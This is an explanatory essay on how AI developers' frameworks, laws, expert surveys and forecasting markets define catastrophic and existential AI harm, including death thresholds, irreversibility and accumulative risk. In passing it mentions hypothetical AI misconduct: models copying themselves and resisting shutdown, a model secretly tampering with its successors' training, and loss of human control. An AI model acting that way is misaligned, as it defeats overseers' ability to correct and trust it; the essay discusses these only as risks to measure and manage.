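The boundary determines how much work Google must do. The critical level requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, while the tracked level requires only an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a model could help a small group make a chemical weapon capable of killing 300 people. Google's staff presumably have a view on whether 300 deaths would be severe, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whether the model needs a safety case.

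Google also combines severity with probability. Several of its critical levels refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". In statistics, expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths. Google doesn't specify whether it uses "expected" in this sense or more loosely.

The baseline also changes during the process. For misuse, "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk, even if that model is dangerous by the original baseline. This reasoning has some merit, since withholding one model may achieve little when an attacker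 can use another. However, if several companies reasoned this way, each could release a dangerous model because the others had.

### xAI and other developers

xAI, which develops the Grok models, went from its own number to California's and then to none in less than a year. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August, xAI (2025) focused on "catastrophic malicious use events". These were attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure, that caused "more than one hundred deaths" or damage above $1 billion. Injuries did not count, and neither did accidents. xAI discussed loss of control separately and gave no death toll for it.

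Unusually, xAI applied this threshold to individual user requests. Grok was supposed to use stronger safeguards if a request posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of such an event. No model could predict from a question about bacteria whether 90 or 110 people would eventually die, so the figure probably only indicated a rough scale.

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, xAI added California's definition to its framework. The current framework, in effect since 30 June (xAI 2026), doesn't specify a number of deaths. It refers to "significant or severe outcomes" and takes its list of possible harms from the EU's definition of systemic risk. xAI also promises to check whether new kinds of risk "meet our significance and severity thresholds", but doesn't state those thresholds.

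xAI removed two other numbers along with the death toll. In 2025, it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Neither number measured catastrophe, and the second was very lenient. But an auditor could have checked both before a release, which isn't possible with a number of deaths, so removing them may matter more than removing the death toll.

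Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, and all three defined the harms in words. Meta's covered devastating, large-scale and possibly irreversible effects on humanity. Microsoft's covered national security and large-scale threats to public safety, and Amazon's covered severe risks to public safety. OpenAI says it drew on Meta's framework for its five tests.

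### The same events under different definitions

To illustrate these differences, the table applies each company's wording on harm to the four invented events from the first section. It assumes that the company's own model was involved and that the risk was foreseeable, and it disregards whether the company tracks that kind of risk.

| Event | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | xAI, August 2025 |
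|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout: 300 deaths, $40 billion in damage | No | No | Yes | No, because there was no weapon or attack |
| Pathogen: 20,000 deaths | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot: 5,000 deaths in separate households | Probably not | Yes | Probably not, because there was no single incident | No |
| Leak: 2,200 deaths over two decades | No | Arguably, if 2,200 is "thousands" | Yes | No |

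Google's framework and xAI's current one don't settle any of these cases.

OpenAI's two definitions differ in more than the size of their thresholds. The Preparedness Framework has the higher threshold, yet it includes the chatbot deaths. The other document probably excludes them because it only counts harm from a single incident. Even so, OpenAI might not track such a risk under the Preparedness Framework. Its engineers could correct the bad advice once they noticed it, so the harm might fail the framework's fifth test.

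The blackout probably isn't a catastrophe under California's SB 53, which requires a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. OpenAI's sentence about 50 fatalities doesn't include that requirement, and its framework's category for loss of control includes any inability to "reliably direct" a model. OpenAI may therefore have promised to manage some accidents that SB 53 leaves out.

### Keeping two definitions at once

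Anthropic and OpenAI give similar reasons for separating their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to focus on the risks it considers most important, rather than expand to "address every obligation we face". OpenAI wants to keep developing its own methods, including methods that go further than the law requires.

It is reasonable for a company to keep its own safety framework separate from the document it writes to comply with the law. A single framework built on California's definition would have to put a risk of 60 deaths in the same category as a risk of human extinction, and the company might then give extinction too little attention. The company would also have to revise its whole approach to safety whenever a legislature changed a definition, as Congress might soon do. With a separate legal document, regulators get a text that follows the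 statute, and the company's researchers can still change its own framework as they learn more.

But the arrangement makes the word "catastrophic" harder to interpret. If Anthropic reported under its voluntary policy that catastrophic risk from its models was low, it would mean existential threats and harms of a similar order. Readers could learn very little from this about the chance of an attack that kills 60 people. The same sentence in a document written for SB 53 would cover that attack. A journalist who quoted either statement without its definition could easily mislead people, even if both statements were true.

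Differences between voluntary and legal definitions may also weaken accountability. When it announced its compliance framework, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models improved or competition grew. That protection is clearest for commitments about harms that the law defines. Many harms in the voluntary policies are larger versions of these, so a promise to prevent a deadly engineered pandemic would fall under both the policies and the law. Others have no legal counterpart. For example, if automated research upset the global balance of power, there might be no single incident and no countable victims, and SB 53's definition would not apply. Commitments about such harms depend mainly on the company's willingness to keep them. Anthropic amended its voluntary policy four times between February and July 2026, recording the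 changes in a public changelog.

### Why numbers have given way to words

Anthropic and xAI have removed the numbers from their own definitions of catastrophic harm, while OpenAI has kept those in its Preparedness Framework. The numbers that company documents now contain often come from laws.

There is a decent case for defining catastrophic harm in words instead of numbers. Nobody has shown why the threshold should be thousands of deaths and not hundreds or millions, and a precise figure can make an arbitrary choice look scientific. Words can also cover harms that a death toll measures poorly, such as the destabilisation of governments. Anthropic makes a related argument about its capability thresholds. It says AI is developing too quickly for the company to specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed one. It therefore asks developers to argue that their systems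 are safe, and accepts that they may disagree considerably about what makes a good argument.

That disagreement is the main drawback of defining a threshold in words instead of numbers. With a number, outsiders can apply a definition to an event, as in the table above, and see when a company has moved its threshold. For example, when OpenAI published a framework with a figure of 50 deaths, anyone could see that it was far below the figure in the company's other document. Anthropic's threshold seems to have risen a great deal when it replaced "thousands of deaths" with "existential threats", but nobody outside the company can work out by how much.

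Critics of OpenAI's framework have focused on other parts of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers that pass all five tests. A danger that nobody yet knows how to test for could kill millions and still fail the second test. OpenAI's "research categories" partly address this by covering risks that don't yet meet the tests, such as nuclear threats and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI studies these risks and may add safeguards, but it doesn't track them as closely as the risks that pass.

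Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard for safeguards "super vague". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't specify how small the probability of that harm must be. This seems the more serious problem, because two people could agree that severe harm begins at 2,000 deaths and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release.

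OpenAI had to make this judgement about Astra in September 2026. It had concluded that Astra was the first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After delaying parts of Astra's development and strengthening its protections, the company decided that these protections did "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model.

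## What survey items and prediction market questions ask

To decide that its protections were sufficient, OpenAI needed some view of how probable severe harm was, but its framework contains no probabilities. Surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets do produce probabilities. However, each probability is a response to a particular question, and the question's wording can matter as much as who answered it.

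### A tenth of humanity

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Besides its 10% threshold for a catastrophe, it had a threshold for extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. A disaster that killed 850 million people and one that left only a few million survivors would therefore both have counted as catastrophes.

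The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that for all causes combined, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%.

Anyone who quotes the tournament therefore needs to say which group made the forecast. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the tournament for "roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century", which is the experts' figure and about eight times the superforecasters'.

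The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end. All the forecasts predate ChatGPT, because participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022. Months of discussion had changed few minds by then, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody was likely to prove them wrong about the distant future soon.

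The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that began in June 2025. Most of its superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute kept the 10% threshold but asked about it under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table combines the panel's results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with those of the institute's earlier tournament. All figures are medians for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of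 humanity within five years.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says risk increases roughly fivefold between its two scenarios. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

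Neither of the panel's rows gives an overall chance of catastrophe. Calculating one requires the probability of each scenario, but an earlier question about the scenarios measures how experts expect panelists to vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert could give this answer either because they were sure that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute originally reported the result as the scenario's probability and corrected its wording after critics pointed out the problem.

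The causal standard also varies. The institute introduces the question as being about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", but its results refer to an "AI-related" catastrophe, which could include a war over computer chips. This difference probably affected the answers somewhat. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Those who attributed more of it to AI argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others regarded the main non-AI dangers as separate. Forecasters who expected exactly the same events could therefore have disagreed about which ones to attribute to AI.

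Some phrases in the institute's summary fit a reading in which the question about all causes counts everyone who dies, while others fit a reading in which it counts only the victims of a catastrophe. About 60 million people die in a normal year, which adds up to nearly 4% of humanity over five years. If those deaths count, a disaster would only have to kill about another 6% to reach the 10% threshold.

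Respondents in the same wave also estimated the chance of a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both thought it had an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 31% chance of an event by 2035, though this is only a rough guide.

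Forecasters thought the most likely sources were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. California's SB 53 uses almost the same death toll in its definition but would exclude most of the infrastructure errors because they involve no weapon, crime or loss of control.

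### A million deaths, $100 billion or the end of democracy

Saeri and colleagues, including researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used a broader definition. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

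The experts considered 24 risks, from privacy loss to weapons. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to estimate how likely each level was "to occur from" that risk "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defines every level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
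|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
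| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied. A disaster that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would therefore be catastrophic, while one that killed 900,000 people and cost $5 billion would be severe.

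The scale also has a gap between severe and catastrophic financial damage. In pilot tests, the researchers found that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year, so they raised the financial minimum for a catastrophe to $100 billion but did not raise the top of the severe level. The invented blackout's 300 deaths make it severe, but its $40 billion in damage fits no level.

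Raising the minimum may not have solved the problem, because the question doesn't require the losses to come from a single incident, so experts could add them up over five years. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to more than $100 billion. AI isn't responsible for all of this crime, but an expert who expected it to play a part in most fraud by 2030 could reasonably predict a "catastrophe" without expecting any event that would ordinarily be called one.

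On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and organisations added no new protections. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for concentration of power. If governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

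These figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, whereas the tournament and the panel reported medians. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, perhaps also the ones that worried them most, and some had nominated themselves for the study. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a convenient reference level and warn that slightly different definitions could have moved some risks across it.

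They also warn against combining the 18 figures. The risks overlap, since a single AI-designed weapon could belong to two categories, and the study had no question about the combined probability. If the risks were instead independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

Readers of public summaries can easily miss the definition of "catastrophic". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the 18 risks as its first takeaway and explains the term further down the page. A researcher quoted by the University of Queensland (2026) described the result as "at least a 10 per cent chance of more than one million deaths", followed by the financial and political alternatives. A reader who stopped after "deaths" would take away a claim that the study doesn't support. Each expert gave one set of probabilities per risk for all ten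 kinds of harm, so the answers don't show how likely they thought a million deaths were.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about extremely bad outcomes since 2016. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their answers to four versions of the question. Three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent got one of the three at random. In the fourth, respondents assumed that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

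| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control" advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

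In the second row, the median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is one way that advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from all such advances. The same thing happened in 2022. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but with samples of this size the difference between the two means is unlikely to be chance. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to picture.

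By contrast, the 100-year deadline left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Most researchers who fear extinction may expect it within a century, or they may have been expressing a general level of worry and paid little attention to the time limit.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the 5% median is robust because it barely changes between the four versions of the question. The median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so it probably wasn't caused by worried researchers choosing to respond in large numbers. The similar results across versions are good evidence that small changes in wording don't affect the median much. But all four versions asked for a percentage, and none gave examples of very unlikely events.

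An experiment connected to the tournament suggests this could matter enormously. The median estimate of extinction risk among college graduates was 5% in one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million in another. The second version used odds and included examples of rare events, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the difference. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. But even if the ratio between the two estimates were a thousand times smaller, the change in wording could turn 5% into about 0.007%. Nobody seems to have tested AI researchers this way.

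The choice of respondents can also have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first question in the table for people attending an event at Harvard, whose median answer beforehand was about 50%. The organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", but the wording explains only part of the difference, because the event attracted people who were already interested in the subject. Even similar groups of researchers can disagree. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median for the "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, whereas the median in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

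Forecasters who disagree can also give closer estimates when a question covers a broader outcome and a longer period. After the tournament, its organisers brought together a group concerned about AI and a group of sceptics. The groups remained about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, they were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm and what form it would take.

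### Questions that somebody has to settle

The organisers of that follow-up had hoped to define existential catastrophe to include the loss of humanity's long-term potential, but dropped the idea because they couldn't write satisfactory resolution criteria for it. A forecasting platform that scores its users has to decide whether the event in a question has occurred. AI Impacts never has to, so it can ask about "severe disempowerment".

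Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, has one of the longest-running questions on global catastrophe. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asks whether the population will fall by that much within any five-year period. In August 2025, the median probability among 398 forecasters was 35%.

This wording makes causation irrelevant, because the judge needs only population figures. But it sets a higher threshold than the tournament did, since births can offset deaths. If births continued at today's rate of about 130 million a year, some 1.5 billion people would have to die within five years for the population to fall by 10%. Births would probably drop in such a disaster, which would reduce the number of deaths required, but an event that killed exactly a tenth of humanity might still not count.

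Questions about the cause and scale of the catastrophe follow from this one. One question in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on Metaculus asks whether an AI failure would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, and the median of 368 forecasters was 35%. Another asks whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. The forecast for that question was 45% in December 2024 and 22% in August 2025. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, also by Tamay, defines near extinction as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years.

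Multiplying these forecasts gives an unreliable estimate. A 35% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI is to blame for it give about a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, and multiplying that by the 22% figure gives about a 2.7% chance of near extinction from AI. But different people answer each question, and they may not agree on what an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" is. The forecast for the last question also roughly halved in eight months, which would halve the final result even if the first two forecasts stayed the same.

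Smaller disasters happen more often, so the judge is more likely to have to decide what caused one. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 25% chance that AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032. One reader pointed out that a large improvement in road safety could technically resolve the question as "yes". If self-driving cars replaced human drivers everywhere and were a thousand times safer, they would still kill slightly more than 1,000 people a year. Counting only deaths from a single incident would exclude these, as would subtracting the deaths that human drivers would have caused.

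On Manifold, where users trade mainly with play money, the person who creates a market normally decides how it resolves. The market *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* covers disasters that kill at least 100,000 people. Its "pandemic" category includes infections that are "natural, emergent, artificial, extraterrestrial, or other". If terrorists used a chatbot to design a virus, the creator would have good reason to choose "pandemic" over "AI", and traders who had correctly predicted an AI disaster might lose. For climate disasters, the creator must judge whether the cause and the harm to people are "easily associable to each other", as the market requires.

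The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a question proposed on its platform in June 2025, is much vaguer. It has a ten-year horizon, and its description is just a link to a CNN story. It would need rules for what "cause" means and which source's death toll to accept.

Covid-19 shows why a question needs to specify how both the cause and the death toll will be judged. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, so a question about deaths from a laboratory leak would have no agreed answer, even though millions died in the pandemic. Deaths passed 10 million by estimates of excess mortality but not by official counts, so the answer to a question with a threshold of 10 million would depend on which source its author had named.

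Even precise criteria can produce surprising results. In the ninth wave, panelists also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models were already public. The ruling follows the question's wording, although many people would have called the order the kind of intervention the question was about.

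### Why nobody can profit from predicting extinction

A trader in the Manifold market thought its prices for AI and nuclear war were too low. The trader reasoned that an AI disaster that killed 100,000 people would quite likely kill billions, so people who bet on it might not live to collect their winnings.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a share pays $1 if a catastrophe happens, and traders care only about money they will be alive to spend. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and a trader would survive it with probability *s*, the fair price to that trader is:

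*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would kill a tenth of humanity, just reaching the tournament's threshold, *s* is 0.9 and the price is about 9 cents, close to the true probability. If the trader has an even chance of surviving, the price falls to about 5 cents. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the price is zero, however likely it is. Survivors might also find that the exchange had closed or that money had lost its value, which would lower the price further.

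Long horizons can instead keep the price too high. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100 trades at 5 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is almost zero. Betting against extinction costs 95 cents and returns $1 in 2100, a gain of about 0.07% a year. A savings account would pay more, so the trader has little reason to bet, and the price can stay too high for decades. Because one effect lowers the price and the other keeps it up, readers can infer very little about traders' beliefs from a market price for extinction.

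Some people also dislike the idea of correctly predicting a catastrophe. A forecaster who commented on the RAND question wrote, "I would hate to be right when millions are killed", and suggested asking about AI regulation instead.

Points don't solve the problem either, since few of the people now forecasting on Metaculus will be around for a resolution in 2100. For questions about the distant future, the tournament's organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. These rewards can be paid within months, which gives people a reason to think carefully about an event even if nobody could collect a reward for predicting it correctly.

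But it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which may be wrong. Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. People who predict opinions well could also be better at judging risk, and some evidence links the skill to accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unknown whether it helps with events that have never happened. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This lowered their accuracy on the reward measure but doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

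## Harm that is irreversible or not counted in deaths and dollars

Many definitions of catastrophe rely on deaths or dollars, partly because whoever settles a forecasting question needs something to count. But some of the outcomes that people fear most from AI could happen without killing anyone in the first year. Humans might permanently lose control of AI systems that run much of the economy. A government might use AI to make itself impossible to remove. A model might secretly tamper with the training of its successors, which would harm nobody at the time but could make a disaster more likely ten years later.

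These outcomes are frightening because nobody can undo or recover from them, whatever their immediate toll. AI Impacts tried to include them by asking about permanent disempowerment, and the MIT study by classing permanent authoritarian rule as catastrophic. Some company frameworks also mention irreversibility, but not all in the same sense.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

A harm can be irreversible because nobody can restore the victims. Every death is irreversible in this sense, so the word adds nothing to a threshold that already counts deaths. It does limit which injuries and losses count, including permanent lung damage but excluding stolen money that a bank refunds.

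"Irreversible" can also mean that nobody can stop a process once it has begun. If thieves publish a model's weights, the developer can't retrieve the copies. A virus may spread too fast for any health service to contain, although it can still die down on its own, as the 1918 influenza did.

In its broadest sense, irreversible harm permanently ruins civilisation's prospects. The Black Death was irreversible for its victims, but it doesn't meet this definition because Europe eventually recovered. A worldwide dictatorship that could never be overthrown would meet it, even if it took power without bloodshed.

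The EU's Code of Practice uses a weaker version. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, one trait that helps to identify systemic risks under the code is being "difficult or impossible to reverse". Harm that is "difficult" to reverse could include solvent pollution of a region's groundwater, which is far less severe than the ruin of a civilisation.

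### How philosophers define existential catastrophe

The broadest definition comes from philosophical work on existential risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is one of four classes. In a second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could achieve. In a third, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In the fourth, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

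Only the first class requires anyone to die. Bostrom points out that the world wars and the 1918 influenza barely show on a graph of world population, and argues that an existential catastrophe is so bad mainly because it destroys the future. He draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the last 1% of deaths made much more difference than the first 99%, contrary to what most people think, because they would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, extinction would prevent at least 10^16 lives, over a million times the number of people alive today.

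That calculation assumes that a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that some theories of population ethics reject this assumption and may not treat extinction as enormously bad. People who hold these theories would probably still want a term that covers a permanent dictatorship.

Greaves gives several reasons not to equate existential catastrophe with extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only premature extinction could be a catastrophe. If our descendants evolved into another species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct without anything bad having happened. More seriously, the definition omits outcomes that might be about as bad as extinction, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, or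 climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

Broadening the definition of existential catastrophe to include any event that loses a large fraction of the value of humanity's future would make the classification depend on how things turn out. In Greaves's example, someone helps a stranger across the road, and through a chain of accidents this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe, although nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship.

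Greaves therefore prefers a definition based on expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

*E*(now) − *E*(if C happens) > *α* × [*E*(now) − *E*(if humanity painlessly dies out at once)]

Here *E* is the expected value of the future and *α* is a large fraction. Greaves says that *α* could be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable.

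Two people who agree on all the facts could classify the same dictatorship differently if they choose different values of *α*. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, a lasting world dictatorship 5 and extinction 0. A dictatorship takes over unexpectedly, and there is a 1% chance that people will one day overthrow it. The expected value falls from nearly 100 to about 6, a loss of 94%, so the takeover qualifies whether *α* is 50% or 90%. It would stop qualifying if the chance of overthrow exceeded about 5% with *α* at 90%, or about 47% with *α* at 50%.

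The example also shows why Greaves is wary of Bostrom's word "potential". If humanity's potential is the best future still open to it, even a 1% chance of escape leaves that potential intact, so the takeover wouldn't count.

One difficulty with a definition based on expected value is deciding which probabilities to use. Personal probabilities are unsuitable because a person might become far more pessimistic after a bad day. Greaves favours the probabilities that the available evidence supports, but admits that these may be hard to work out.

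The phrase "if C happens" is also ambiguous. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent, while the public still hopes to overthrow it. Years later, people discover the truth. If "if C happens" means "if we learn that C has happened", the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right, because it makes the future look far worse. That seems wrong, since the discovery only reveals a loss that the takeover had already caused. Greaves's solution is to consider only what the event would cause.

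Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise the definition would include a brief period of suffering so vast that it outweighed everything good to come, even if life then returned to normal. The cases that worry people in practice make the whole future worse.

All of this shows that irreversibility is usually a matter of degree, and that a definition can include an event because it raises the odds of harm, even if most of that harm has not yet occurred. But it does not give regulators a test they could use to apply a threshold.

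### Catastrophes that accumulate

All these definitions refer to "an event", which suggests a single moment when things go wrong. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view. Its standard example is a superintelligent AI that pursues a badly chosen goal and overwhelms humanity. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

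Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, hackers can exploit millions of household devices, and surveillance and mass unemployment have destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

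California's SB 53 and OpenAI's legal framework both have a single-incident rule, which works poorly for this story because it directs attention to the model behind the final attack. The cyberattack would count under SB 53 if a model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. The years of manipulation and unemployment would not count, even though the same blackout might have killed far fewer people in a healthier society. Someone could argue that the earlier models materially contributed to the final incident, but it would be very hard to work out how much each had contributed over more than a decade.

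Dropping the rule would create the opposite problem, because the harms from almost any widely used product add up to a large total over enough time. A definition that included accumulated harm would need a way to distinguish merely common damage from damage that weakens society's ability to recover.

It is also debatable whether accumulated damage could be irreversible. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

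Developers mostly test for sudden catastrophes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control and finds that leading developers' capability assessments typically focus on the sudden kind, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

### A quiet takeover under three frameworks

The irreversibility clauses in company frameworks cover cases like this invented one. The governing party of a large democracy uses AI models to send each voter tailored falsehoods and to find pretexts for removing its opponents from the electoral roll. After narrowly winning an election, it uses the same models to select loyal judges and identify disloyal officials. Nobody dies and the economy keeps growing, but within six years no election can remove the party from power.

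SB 53 would not count this as a catastrophe, but the EU might count it as a systemic risk because it harms fundamental rights. None of the three company clauses clearly covers it.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes five tests, the last of which requires the harm to be either immediate or beyond remedy. The takeover probably passes that test, but it must also pass the severity test, which counts only casualties and economic damage. A permanent harm that involves neither fails the severity test, unless one includes what the regime may do decades later.

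OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It said many of them needed society-wide solutions, and it now handles political manipulation mainly through its usage rules and misuse investigations. But OpenAI does track AI self-improvement, which it describes as "potentially irremediable" and whose harmful consequences it calls hard to predict. Since it tracks that danger without a clear account of how it would cause a particular number of deaths, it could presumably track entrenched political power too.

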